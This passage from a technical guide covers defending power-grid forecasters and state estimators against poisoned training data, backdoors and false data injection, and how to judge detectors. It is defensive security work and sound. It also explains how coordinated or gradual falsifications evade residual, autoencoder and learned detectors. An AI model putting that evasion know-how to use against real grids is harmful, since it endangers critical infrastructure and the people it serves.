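The backdoored models were also less accurate without a trigger. On the electricity data, the BackTime models' average error was 66% higher than that of models trained on clean data. A utility with trusted data could have noticed that. The difference was much smaller on most of the other datasets, so good accuracy without a trigger doesn't rule out a backdoor.

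### A safer retraining procedure

The utility should keep each version of its training data, with the original readings, any later corrections and a record of the devices the readings passed through. It should also record which version each model was trained on. If someone discovers that a concentrator has been compromised since March, the utility can then list every affected model. It should store the versions where someone with access to the live archive can't edit them.

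**New readings should wait in quarantine** before they enter the training data, though the forecaster can still use them as live inputs. The delay leaves time for slower evidence, such as billing disputes, late feeder totals or news of a break-in. It won't cover every intrusion, since signs of intruders at the large Polish heat-and-power plant went back nine months before the attempted sabotage. But a nine-month quarantine would keep demand from new data centres and heat pumps out of the training data for too long, so a month or two is probably more practical, with rollback if falsified readings are discovered later.

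The utility also needs a **trusted holdout set** of past loads that it never trains on and that arrived by a route the attacker can't reach. Feeder readings collected through SCADA may be suitable if the attack is on the AMI. A holdout set from the same archive as the training data can make things worse. If falsification has raised all the recent records by 5%, a model that has learned the false level will forecast 105 MW when the true load is 100 MW. When tested against the false records, this model appears to have no error, while an older model trained on accurate data appears to forecast nearly 5% too low.

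Before putting a new model into use, the utility should compare it with the old one on the trusted loads. It should check whether the forecasts are too high or too low in each season, hour and area, because an overall average can hide the effect of falsified data from a single month, such as July. The comparison should also include a much older model, because monthly retraining could move the forecast by almost 13% in a year if each new model is allowed to differ from the last by 1%. Some of that movement may be real growth in demand, which the trusted loads would also show.

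If the new model proves bad, the utility can roll back to an earlier one. It must also pause scheduled retraining, or the next run will use the same false data. It can then remove or replace the suspect readings, retrain from the last version it trusts and repeat the comparison. The utility needs to keep old models and data for longer than an intruder is likely to go undetected.

### When unusual data are honest

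Suppose the town in the heating example really used 50% more power on the three coldest days because backup heaters switched on. The records would be identical to the falsified ones. For the next such day, L1 regression would forecast 50 MW, but the load would be 75 MW. Least squares would forecast 65 MW, still too low but much closer. The robust method would have discarded the only evidence of how the town behaves in severe cold, when a shortage would do the most harm.

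Published results show similar losses of accuracy. In one zone that all of Luo and colleagues' models predicted very badly, the error on honest data was 139% with least squares and 160% with their weighted model. On unfalsified weather data, SafeTime wrongly flagged 8 of the 21 channels, and replacing their values raised the forecast error by 4.4%. On the other four datasets, the increase was at most 0.22%. The loss can be much larger when there is an attack. In one test on the weather data, Obioma and colleagues found SafeTime removed the backdoor but tripled the ordinary error, from 10.1 to 30.3.

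A utility should quarantine data from unusual periods until someone has checked it, instead of deleting it automatically. For a cold snap, an independent feeder meter could show whether the recorded load was real. If there isn't one, the utility can train one model with the disputed days and one without. If both forecasts would lead to the same operating decision, the check can wait. If one model forecasts 50 MW and the other 75 MW, it is safer to schedule enough generation for 75 MW until someone finds out which is right.

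## Detecting coordinated false measurements

Detecting an exact coordinated falsification requires information that the residual test does not use, such as the grid's state a minute earlier or its usual behaviour. The operator can also change the grid slightly, so that false readings calculated for the old settings no longer match the grid.

### Comparing readings with a forecast

One kind of detector predicts the next state from recent estimates, works out what each meter should then show, and compares this with the actual readings. In the DC model, the difference is

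$$\nu_t = z_t - H\hat{x}_{t|t-1}$$

where $\hat{x}_{t|t-1}$ is the state forecast for time $t$ from data up to time $t-1$. The detector raises an alarm if $\nu_t$ is large compared with the usual forecast error. False data of the form $Hc$ move the state estimate but not the forecast, which the detector made before they arrived, so $\nu_t$ changes by the full $Hc$.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes state estimators that already make such forecasts. They use versions of the Kalman filter, which predicts the state and then blends the prediction with new readings.

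Suppose a detector for the invented three-bus grid forecasts that the angles will stay at their last estimated values, and flags any change of more than 0.06. The coordinated falsification from the earlier example raises $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ by 0.1 each, which moves both angles by 0.1 at once, so the detector flags it. If the attacker instead moves the angles by 0.01 per estimate, the detector flags nothing, because it compares each false estimate with the previous one. After ten estimates, or five minutes at one every 30 seconds, the angles are wrong by the same 0.1.

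Drayer and Routtenberg (2018), in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, tried comparing consecutive time steps on a 14-bus grid, but this detected only very large falsifications. They drew each state's loads at random, though, so consecutive states probably differed more than they would in a real grid.

A forecast based on the calendar and trustworthy weather data could expose the gradual attack, because the false estimates don't affect it. In the example, the apparent load rises from 30 to 50 MW, which no reasonable load forecast would predict. A load redistribution attack leaves the total load unchanged, so the operator would need a forecast for each bus or small area, and these are less accurate than forecasts of the total.

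These detectors also raise false alarms when the grid changes unexpectedly. When a large generator trips, for example, accurate readings suddenly differ from the forecast, and the detectors flag them just when the operator most needs the state estimate.

Some older methods check whether readings are statistically similar to past ones. Sayghe and colleagues note that an attacker can get past several of them by replacing current readings with old ones that have the same distribution.

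### Learning what honest readings look like

Many early machine-learning detectors were classifiers, which learn from examples labelled as genuine or false. Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues tested several on standard test grids in *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (2015). They reported better results than with residual-based detection, even for falsifications that leave no residual. Classifiers can detect these because the false readings may still be far from the genuine ones in the training examples.

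A classifier cannot detect a false measurement from its value alone if that value is also a normal honest reading. For example, if the honest value is 3 and an attacker subtracts 1, the classifier sees a 2, which it cannot distinguish from an honest 2.

Utilities have few recordings of real attacks, but an autoencoder doesn't need them because it trains only on genuine readings. It is a neural network that compresses each set of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the set from them. Training makes it good at rebuilding genuine readings, so it flags any set that it rebuilds badly.

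In the three-bus grid, all the load is at bus 3, so the flows $P_{12}$, $P_{13}$ and $P_{23}$ are always in the proportion 1:2:1. A simple autoencoder that compresses them into one number will learn this proportion. The table shows what it does with four sets of readings.

| Situation | Readings | Rebuilt readings | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 |
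| $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ raised by 0.1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.05 |
| All three readings doubled | 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 |
| Honest, with a new 10 MW load at bus 2 | 0.17, 0.23, 0.07 | 0.12, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.05 |

The coordinated falsification passes the residual test, but the autoencoder detects it because the false readings imply a load at bus 2, where there has never been one. The autoencoder misses the doubled readings, which look like an ordinary increase at bus 3. It also flags a real new load at bus 2, with exactly the same error as the falsification. Because an autoencoder detects unusual states, an attacker can avoid detection by imitating a usual one.

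*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several learned detectors on small coordinated falsifications. In the DC model, the paper's autoencoder showed no detectable response on a 14-bus grid but did better on larger ones. An LSTM and a transformer-based detector worked well on the 14-bus grid, but on larger grids they had trouble locating the attack and raised false alarms after it had ended. With the full AC equations, the autoencoder became less accurate on every grid.

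### Using the electrical topology

Drayer and Routtenberg's detector uses the fact that directly connected buses usually have similar voltages. It splits the estimated state into patterns, some of which vary smoothly across the grid and others sharply from one bus to the next. Without falsified data, the state consists mostly of smooth patterns. The detector keeps only the sharp ones and raises an alarm if any is stronger than a threshold, which they set at the average for past states plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

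This method needs no examples of attacks, and it could detect falsifications that pass the residual test. But it flagged roughly 50%, 30% and 5% of unfalsified states with thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the average, respectively. It was weakest at buses with few or weak connections, because even a large false change there adds little to the sharp patterns.

Graph neural networks learn such patterns instead of relying on a fixed rule. They combine values from neighbouring buses, as the graph forecasters do, and classify the readings as genuine or false. A graph transformer also learns how much weight to give each of the other buses, including distant ones.

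Most graph detectors are classifiers, so they learn from both simulated attacks and genuine readings. They should work well when an attacker falsifies readings in one part of the grid and nearby readings don't match. They should miss a falsification that makes the whole neighbourhood look normal, and they may miss one that differs greatly from the simulated attacks. A change in the electrical topology can make genuine readings look wrong unless the operator updates the model.

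### Adding the power-flow equations

A physics-informed detector learns from the same data, but its training also penalises violations of the laws of electricity. Elnour and colleagues, in the study that also chose sensor sites, trained a graph transformer in this way. For each bus, the model uses the size and angle of the voltage, $V$ and $\theta$, the size and angle of the current, $I$ and $\delta$, and the real and reactive power, $P$ and $Q$. The penalty for real power is

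$$\bigl(P - VI\cos(\theta - \delta)\bigr)^2$$

averaged over the samples. A similar term covers reactive power, and both count for a fifth as much as the ordinary classification error.

Suppose $V = 1$, $I = 0.5$ and the two angles are equal, so $P$ should be 0.5. If an attacker raises only the power reading to 0.6, the two sides of the equation differ by 0.1. If the attacker also raises the current reading to 0.6, the equation holds again. An attacker who controls all the sensors at a bus can therefore pass this check.

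The penalty also applies to each bus separately, so it doesn't test whether the power leaving one bus arrives at the next. A fuller set of equations would test this, but an exact falsification satisfies those equations too.

The reactive-power term is also wrong in Elnour and colleagues' published formula, which has a cosine where there should be a sine. If their software contains the same mistake, part of the penalty trained the model to fit a false relationship.

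The detector was trained on two types of attack. One multiplies readings by a factor slightly above or below 1, and the other adds or subtracts a random fraction of each reading's normal range. The detector was then tested on load redistribution attacks, which were not in its training data. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Among the graph models without physics, GraphSAGE performed best on all seven test systems.

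| Test system | False samples detected | Honest samples flagged | F1 | F1 of GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 90.3% | 0.23% | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| 30-bus | 80.1% | 0.75% | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| IEEE 30-bus | 86.5% | 0.52% | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| 39-bus | 98.9% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 57-bus | 86.1% | 0.02% | 92.5% | 88.2% |
| 118-bus | 82.3% | 0.08% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| 200-bus | 82.9% | 0.03% | 91.7% | 89.9% |

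The average F1 is 93%, but the detector missed about 13% of the false samples. Elnour and colleagues give the mean false-positive rate as 0.3% in one place and 2% in another. The average of the seven results is 0.23%, and none is above 0.75%, so the 2% figure must be wrong. It may be a typo for 0.2%.

On average, the detector's F1 was about 2 percentage points higher than GraphSAGE's and 27.5 points higher than that of a graph transformer without physics. Adding physics didn't help every design, however. These are the average F1 scores for the three designs that Elnour and colleagues tested both ways:

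| Graph model | Without physics | With physics |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Diffusion network | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Transformer | 65.3% | 92.8% |

The transformer's large gain may be partly due to how readily each version flagged samples. On the 118-bus system, the plain transformer detected only 9% of the false samples, but it flagged no genuine ones. A lower alarm threshold might have made it much better without any physics.

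A more serious limitation is that all the simulated attacks left large violations of the AC power-flow equations. An ordinary residual test might therefore have detected many of them, but Elnour and colleagues compared their detector only with other graph models. The 93% score is good evidence that the detector can recognise poorly coordinated falsifications, but not that it can recognise those that satisfy the equations exactly.

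### Falsifications that hide in the noise

Some changes in the estimated state hardly affect the readings. If a line has a susceptance of 0.01, for example, changing the angle across it by 0.1 changes its flow by only 0.001, far less than a typical meter error of 0.01. In such cases, an attacker can make the estimated angles wrong with very small changes to the readings.

Li and colleagues designed a detector for this kind of attack. It works in four steps:

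1. It collects a history of readings, with 1,440 samples in some of their tests.
2. It divides each sample by its overall size and subtracts the average. This keeps the physical relationships between readings, which the more common method of rescaling each sensor separately would change.
3. It finds the main patterns in which the readings vary together, and keeps as many as there are unknown angles. The remaining patterns should contain little except noise.
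4. It measures how much of each sample lies in those remaining patterns, and flags the sample if the amount exceeds a threshold set from the data.

Tests of the new detector used four grids of 14 to 118 buses, with load profiles from a utility in Pittsburgh. In one example, the attack changed the estimated states by more than 5% without triggering the residual test. The new detector responded clearly during the attack on all four grids. It also responded clearly with the AC equations, though its scores were more erratic.

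The detector worked with measurement noise up to about 0.01, which is typical for PMUs. With noise of about 0.08 or more on the 14-bus grid, an attacker could shift the states by 5% without being detected. Missing readings affected detection less on the larger grid. The F1 score fell by less than 0.2 on the 118-bus grid when fewer than 135 readings were missing, but it fell to about 0.7 on the 14-bus grid with ten missing.

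These results seem to conflict with the method's own mathematics. In the three-bus grid, the only remaining pattern is $P_{12} + P_{23} - P_{13}$. The coordinated falsification adds 0.1 to both $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$, and these changes cancel in the pattern, so the detector should miss the falsification just as the residual test does. It should also miss any other falsification of the exact form $Hc$, including the small ones used in the tests.

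The attacker may have learned the grid's relationships from noisy readings. Li and colleagues prove that this leaves a trace. The trace grows with the size of the falsification and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples the attacker has, so four times as many samples make it half as large.

Another possibility is that genuine readings vary so little at the grid's weak spots that the detector misclassifies this variation as noise. It would then flag a false change there as unusual, much as an autoencoder would. In either case, the method is unlikely to detect a falsification that fits the grid exactly and resembles a normal change in load.

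The harm from these small attacks may also be limited. In the DC model, the estimated flows on metered lines stay nearly correct because the readings barely change. The main risk is to calculations that use the voltage angles or the flows on unmetered lines.

### Changing line settings to expose false data

The detectors described so far only analyse readings. In a moving-target defence, the operator changes the grid so that false data designed for the old configuration leave a residual. Operators usually do this with D-FACTS devices, which are installed on lines to steer power flows and can raise or lower a line's reactance. This also changes the line's susceptance, which in the DC model is one divided by its reactance. The operator changes some of the device settings without announcing it, enters the new values in the estimator's model, and runs the ordinary residual test.

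In the three-bus grid, suppose the operator cuts the susceptance of line 1–3 from 1 to 0.8. Honest readings now satisfy

$$P_{12} + P_{23} = 1.25\,P_{13}$$

instead of $P_{12} + P_{23} = P_{13}$. An attacker who doesn't know this still adds 0.1 to $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$. The left side rises by 0.1 and the right side by 0.125, so the readings disagree by 0.025. With otherwise perfect readings, the test value is

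$$J = \frac{0.025^2}{(1^2 + 1.25^2 + 1^2)\times 0.01^2} \approx 1.8$$

which is below the threshold of 3.84. A falsification three times as large gives a value nine times as high, about 16, and the test detects it.

Larger changes in reactance expose smaller falsifications:

| Increase in line 1–3's reactance | New susceptance | Test value for the original falsification | Largest increase in both readings that still passes |
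|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 1.2 | 18 MW |
| 25% | 0.80 | 1.8 | 15 MW |
| 50% | 0.67 | 5.9 | 8 MW |

Intermittent alarms can also help the operator detect falsified data. With ordinary meter errors, the test would flag the original falsification about 26% of the time after the 25% change, compared with 5% for unfalsified readings. A single alarm would be weak evidence of falsification, but an operator who counted alarms over many estimates would notice the higher rate.

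The change also exposes recorded readings that the attacker replays. The true flow on line 1–3 falls from 20 to 18.5 MW, and more power goes through bus 2. If the attacker keeps sending the old flows of 10, 20 and 10 MW, the test value is about 7.

Changing one line doesn't expose every falsification. An attacker can raise $P_{12}$ by 0.1 and lower $P_{23}$ by 0.1, which leaves both sides of the new equation unchanged. Changing another line would expose this falsification, but other combinations would then pass. To rule out every falsification that fits both the old and new settings, the grid needs at least twice as many readings as unknown angles. The three-bus grid has three readings and two unknown angles, so some falsification always fits both. Changing a line that belongs to no loop doesn't help, because in the DC model its flow depends only on the loads and generators at each end.

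The defence depends on keeping the new settings secret. An attacker who can read the control centre's network model, or the commands to the D-FACTS devices, can recalculate the false data. An attacker can also learn the new relationships from readings over time. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) cites estimates that changing the settings every few hours is often enough to prevent this.

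Each change of settings also affects any learned detector, because it changes the relationships among genuine readings. Chen and colleagues suggest preparing the next detector while the current settings are still in use. In their tests, retraining one neural network took 19 seconds, and building a group of ten took about 26 minutes.

### What the line changes cost

Operators normally set line reactances to keep generation costs or power losses low, so changing them for security usually costs money. In the three-bus grid, the changed flows do no harm unless line 1–2 is near its limit. If it is, the operator may have to use a more expensive generator.

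Chen and colleagues tested changes to the settings of D-FACTS devices on seven lines of a 14-bus grid, using falsifications designed to get past both the residual test and a neural network. Large changes let the residual test detect over 99% of the falsifications but raised generation costs by 1.6%. Small changes raised costs by only 0.1%, but the residual test then detected just 9%. Combining the small changes with a group of ten neural networks brought detection back above 99%, as long as the attacker still relied on the old settings and the old neural network.

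In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) compared several ways of choosing the changes. They put devices on about 20% of lines and let each device change its line's reactance by up to 50%. Their method uses diffusion models, which learn from earlier solutions to propose several different sets of changes. The table compares it with two conventional methods under a residual test that flags 5% of honest samples.

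| Method | Extra cost per hour, 118-bus | Detected, 118-bus | Extra cost per hour, 300-bus | Detected, 300-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit optimisation | $5,300 | 95.7% | $18,600 | 94.1% |
| Data-driven optimisation | $15,700 | 93.2% | $45,200 | 90.8% |
| Diffusion models | $1,700 | 98.5% | $5,400 | 97.3% |

The most expensive method detected the fewest falsifications. Even the cheapest would cost about $15 million a year on the 118-bus grid if the operator used it continuously. Verma and colleagues simulated a 118-bus grid with a total generation cost of about $135,000 an hour. If Xiao and Weng's grid cost about the same to run, the methods would raise that cost by 1% to 12%.

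The high detection rates also depend on the size of the simulated falsifications. Xiao and Weng moved the voltages and angles by at least a tenth of their normal range, and often by much more. Smaller falsifications are harder to expose, as the three-bus example shows. The 50% limit on reactance is also an assumption of the simulation, and an operator's devices may allow less. In the three-bus grid, a 20% limit would let falsifications more than twice as large go unnoticed.

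Some devices may already be controlling power flows when the operator wants to use them for security. Xiao and Weng found that when about 20% of devices were unavailable, at least one of the sets of changes proposed by the diffusion models remained usable in about 80% of cases, compared with about 25% for cost-benefit optimisation, which proposes only one set. Having several sets to choose from also makes it harder for an adaptive attacker to learn the settings. However, about 6% of the diffusion models' sets led to no workable power flow on the 118-bus grid, so the operator has to simulate each one before using it.

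Before paying for this defence, an operator should repeat the three-bus calculation for the real grid, using the range of the installed devices and the actual meter errors. This would show how large a falsification could still pass undetected, and the operator can compare that with the error its decisions can tolerate. If the falsification is too large, the money might be better spent on securing a few more readings. The operator could also save money by changing the line settings only after another detector has raised an alarm, an approach from earlier work that Chen and colleagues mention.

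### Adding a known signal

In watermarking, a grid operator's controller adds a small, private random signal to its commands, then tests whether the sensor readings have the right relationship to those commands. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the general method but applies it to vehicles. Researchers have also applied watermarking to automatic generation control and grid-connected solar systems, according to the references in *Deep-Learning-based Frequency-Domain Watermarking for Energy System Time Series Data Asset Protection* (2025).

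Suppose there is a battery at bus 3 of the original three-bus grid. Before each reading, a secret random sequence decides whether the battery charges or discharges at 1 MW. Charging raises the flow on line 1–3 by 0.67 MW, and discharging lowers it by the same amount. The operator calculates

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\,(z_t - \bar{z})$$

where $r_t$ is 1 when the battery charges and −1 when it discharges, $z_t$ is the flow reading and $\bar{z}$ is its average. Genuine readings give a result of about 0.67 MW. Replayed or invented readings give a result near zero, because the attacker didn't know the sequence.

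If meter errors and changes in demand typically move each reading by 1 MW, and do so independently, the result from 100 readings is uncertain by about 0.1 MW, which makes 0.67 easy to distinguish from zero. At one reading every five seconds, the test takes a little over eight minutes. The signal needs little energy, but repeatedly switching between charging and discharging could wear out the battery sooner.

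This test misses an attacker who adds a constant 10 MW to every genuine reading, because those readings still contain the battery's signal. Also checking whether the rest of the variation is as expected can help in a well-understood system, such as a generator's control loop, but it helps less on a line whose flow depends on unpredictable customers. The operator also has to protect the battery's commands, because an attacker who controls a device they pass through can add the expected signal to the false readings.

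## Judging a detector's reported performance

A detector's score depends on the false readings in the test as well as on the detector. A high score may mean only that the false readings were easy to recognise, or that the test left out the false alarms an operator would have to handle.

### The Vanderbilt detector

The anomaly detector that ran alongside the Vanderbilt load forecaster was an autoencoder. It flagged a meter if the error in reconstructing its readings exceeded the largest error seen in training. Zhou and colleagues first tested it by adding random noise at a 20% level to 30% of the meters. It classified 98.1% of the meters correctly and missed 2% of the altered ones.

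They then tried the attacker from their forecasting test, who knew how both the forecaster and the detector worked. With the same share of meters altered and a 20% limit on each change, the detector missed 98% of the altered meters. (The paper labels the missed meters "false positives", but they are false negatives.)

Changes of similar size can therefore be very easy or very hard to detect. Random noise makes readings erratic in ways the training data are not, while this attacker kept only changes the detector would accept. An attacker with full knowledge is a worst case, and the study doesn't include one who knows less.

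Accuracy is also a poor measure here. With 32 of 109 meters altered, a detector that never flagged anything would still classify 71% of the meters correctly.

### Ten detectors on a 300-bus grid

Islam and colleagues compared ten learned detectors on a simulated 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses. The attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of these sensors and used one of eight kinds of attack, seven from earlier work and one new. The detectors included tree ensembles, an LSTM and several graph networks, three of them physics-informed.

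The physics-informed models did best. The strongest, a graph transformer of the kind Elnour and colleagues built, missed an average of 10.8% of attacked hours. But that average combines two very different results, as the table shows for six of the detectors.

| Detector | Missed, seven earlier attacks | Missed, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed transformer | 2% | 74% |
| Physics-informed diffusion network | 2% | 75% |
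| Physics-informed convolutional network | 4% | 81% |
| Transformer without physics | 28% | 83% |
| XGBoost | 22% | 90% |
| Random forest | 30% | 94% |

The new attack passed the chi-square test 83.5% of the time and evaded the strongest learned detector 73.8% of the time. Limiting the attacker's access made surprisingly little difference. The strongest detector missed 69% of attacked hours when the attacker controlled only nine sensor buses, 83% with 52 buses, and 64% with all 87.

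Islam and colleagues trained every detector on examples of all eight attacks, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain these misses. The new attack also caused large errors in the estimated loads at individual buses. Ignoring sign, these errors added up to 22% of the total load on average, although overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in the total.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The total demand came from a year of real PJM data, but the loads at individual buses were synthetic, built from standard daily patterns for homes, shops and factories plus random variation. Real loads are less regular, which could make false values harder to spot but also harder to invent, so it is unclear whether the synthetic loads made detection look better or worse than it would be in practice. Islam and colleagues also designed the new attack and implemented the seven older ones themselves.

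There is no record of the new attack on a real grid either. It was tested offline on one simulated grid, so the results don't show how likely such an attack is or whether an intruder could carry it out. The 73.8% miss rate is a reason to be cautious about averages, but it isn't a good estimate of the miss rate on a real grid.

An assessor should therefore ask for a separate detection rate for each attack. Hoque and colleagues give these rates for a detector that monitored only network traffic, using recordings of a real control protocol. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that simply changed a value, which is the figure that matters most to someone protecting predictions.

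### How many alarms are real

Attacks are rare, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a share $p$ of hours is attacked, the detector catches a share $d$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of honest hours, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

As an invented example, suppose a detector checks the readings every hour, an attacker falsifies them in one hour out of 1,000 (about nine hours a year), and the detector catches 95% of those hours.

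| False-positive rate | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 438 | 8 | 2% |
| 1% | 88 | 8 | 9% |
| 0.3% | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 8 | 49% |

A detector that checks the data hourly with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 438 false alarms a year. If each takes an engineer two hours to investigate, that is 876 hours, roughly half of one person's working time. After the first hundred, the engineer may well stop looking closely.

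One attacked hour in 1,000 is also a high assumption, because there are no documented cases of anyone falsifying measurements to distort a forecast or state estimate. If one hour in 100,000 were attacked, a detector with a 0.3% false-positive rate would raise over 300 false alarms for every attack it detected.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

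Alarms often look more reliable in tests than they would be where attacks are rare, because half the test samples are attacks. In the 300-bus comparison, about 95% of the strongest detector's alarms were correct for most of the older attacks. If only one hour in 1,000 were attacked, about 2% of its alarms would be correct for those attacks and about 0.5% for the new attack.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector runs. A state estimator that runs every 30 seconds produces 2,880 estimates a day, so even a 0.3% false-alarm rate means about nine false alarms a day, though several may have the same cause. Hoque and colleagues' network detector checked two-minute windows and flagged 2.4% of those without falsified data, or about six per eight-hour shift. They say a control room would need a much lower rate.

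Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If each catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of honest hours, and their errors are independent, about 27% of their joint alarms would be real, compared with 2% for one detector alone. But a cold snap or a tripped generator could easily set off both at once, so an assessor needs to know how often they raise false alarms together.

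### Does it detect attacks it wasn't trained on?

In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained five detectors on an older kind of attack on a 14-bus grid. Four of them had F1 scores of at least 98.9% against that attack. Those four scored zero against false data produced by a neural network, and the fifth scored 9%.

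The ordinary residual test also missed the new false data, because they fitted the grid's equations more closely than genuine readings do. Genuine readings contain meter errors, which gave a test value of about 41 on this grid. The false readings gave a value of only about 8, well below the alarm threshold of 56.9, yet they caused a typical error of 4.9 MW on the worst-affected line, about 16% of its flow.

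A test that also flags unusually low values scored about 97% without any training on attacks. But it needs a good model of the meter errors. When errors at different meters were correlated, a version that set its limits from honest data scored only about 64%. Liu, Wu and Liu do not study attackers who make their false data look suitably noisy, leaving them to future work.

The 300-bus comparison included no such test. A developer can run one by leaving a kind of attack out of the training data, testing the detector on it, and repeating this for each kind. The lowest resulting detection rate is more informative than the average.

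### Does it withstand an attacker who knows about it?

Hoque and colleagues tested one detector against increasingly well-informed attackers. The detector classified half-second recordings of electrical and network data as normal operation or one of five types of attack. The scores below are the average F1 across the six categories.

| Changes to the detector's inputs | Original detector | After adversarial training |
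|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – |
| Best of many random changes | 79% | 93% |
| Changes designed on a substitute model | 80% | 90% |
| Changes designed by querying the detector itself | 67% | 82% |
| The same, with network data changed too | 34% | 55% |

A developer who tested only with attacks built on the substitute model would have reported a score of 80%, but an attacker able to query the detector could reduce it to 67% or 34%. These attackers changed the detector's inputs directly, without having to keep them consistent with the laws of electricity, so the lower figures are worst cases.

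On a simulated 14-bus grid, a similar detector caught only 26% of the attacker's false states, even though those states had to satisfy the physical limits of the DC model. Adversarial training raised the detection rate to 53%.

Defences against adaptive attackers can also add false alarms. Hoque and colleagues made the first detector more robust by adding random noise to its inputs and taking a majority vote. Its score against the attacker who queried it rose from 67% to 80%, but it also flagged 9.1% of genuine samples. An assessor should ask for the false-positive rate with every defence switched on.

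### Does it work after the grid is switched?

Liu, Wu and Liu studied how line switching affects learned detectors by training them on one layout of the 14-bus grid and testing them on three others without retraining.

| Information the detector used | F1, original layout | F1, other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 75% | 0% |
| All residuals separately | 98% | 0.2–44% |
| Sum of squared residuals only | 99.5% | 99.4% |

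Training the raw-measurement detector on up to ten layouts raised its score on new layouts to only about 50%. The sum of squared residuals worked much better because the estimator had already accounted for the new layout. The estimator can do this only if the control centre has the correct topology, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who also falsifies breaker signals.

The test should include grid layouts used in practice, such as those during planned maintenance. It should also count the false alarms after each change of layout, since a detector that flags every reading after a change would appear to have an excellent detection rate.

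### Are the training and test periods separate?

Readings taken a few minutes apart are often nearly identical. If a developer shuffles them before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector may have trained on a near copy of each test sample. Hoque and colleagues measured the effect by testing the same detector in four ways.

| How they divided the data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 96% |
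| In unbroken blocks of time | 93% |
| Trained on earlier data, tested on the next period, at eight points in time | 88% |
| Trained on the first 75%, tested on the last 25% | 80% |

Shuffling also distorted comparisons between models. A neural network that took several consecutive samples as input scored highest of five models on shuffled data, at 99%, but its score fell to 87% when the test data came later than the training data. Each model's scores on the two tests differed by 5 to 12 percentage points, while the four best models were only about 3 points apart in the later-period test.

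Even the 80% may be too high, because each type of attack was recorded in a separate session and the detector could have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack. The two inputs it relied on most were the number of packets and their total length, which could reflect how busy the network was that day. An assessor should check that attacked and unaltered samples come from the same periods.

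These problems are common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, including the use of test data during training. Every paper had at least three. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of datasets for industrial control systems. Only seven fully addressed how to divide the data, and none reported tests on a continuous stream of data like the one a control room receives. Of the 83 datasets in those studies, 15.7% came from real operations.

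Islam and colleagues separated their training and test data well. They divided the year into unbroken blocks and kept the 24 hours of history before each block separate, so no reading appeared in both. A utility could go further by training on one year and testing on the next, which would also show how well the detector performs with new solar panels and heat pumps on the grid.

### Was the threshold fixed in advance?

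Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In a test, a developer can try every threshold and report the best result, but an operator has to choose one before knowing which readings are false.

Some published measures use the first approach. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in time series, reports a "Best F1", the highest F1 score across all thresholds. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate but states that it found them from the test labels afterwards. Such figures are useful for comparing models, but an operator shouldn't expect to match them.

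It is better to set the threshold on separate validation data and keep it fixed during the final test, as Kampourakis and colleagues recommend. The measured false-positive rate will then differ somewhat from the target. Islam and colleagues aimed for 5% and measured 5.36%. Hoque and colleagues aimed for 5% with two detectors on a 118-bus grid and measured 6.7% for one and 1.1% for the other. An assessor should ask for the measured rate over a period long enough to include bad weather and equipment failures.

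### How long does detection take?

Point adjustment, a common scoring method, counts a whole attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any time during it. If an attack lasts ten hours and the detector raises its only alarm in the last hour, its detection rate for that attack is 100% with point adjustment but 10% when each hour is scored separately.

Point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if any hour of it is flagged, can make a useless detector look good. A detector that flagged 5% of hours at random would be credited with detecting 71% of day-long attacks. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* uses point adjustment for its main F1 score but also reports a version that requires an alarm near the start of the attack.

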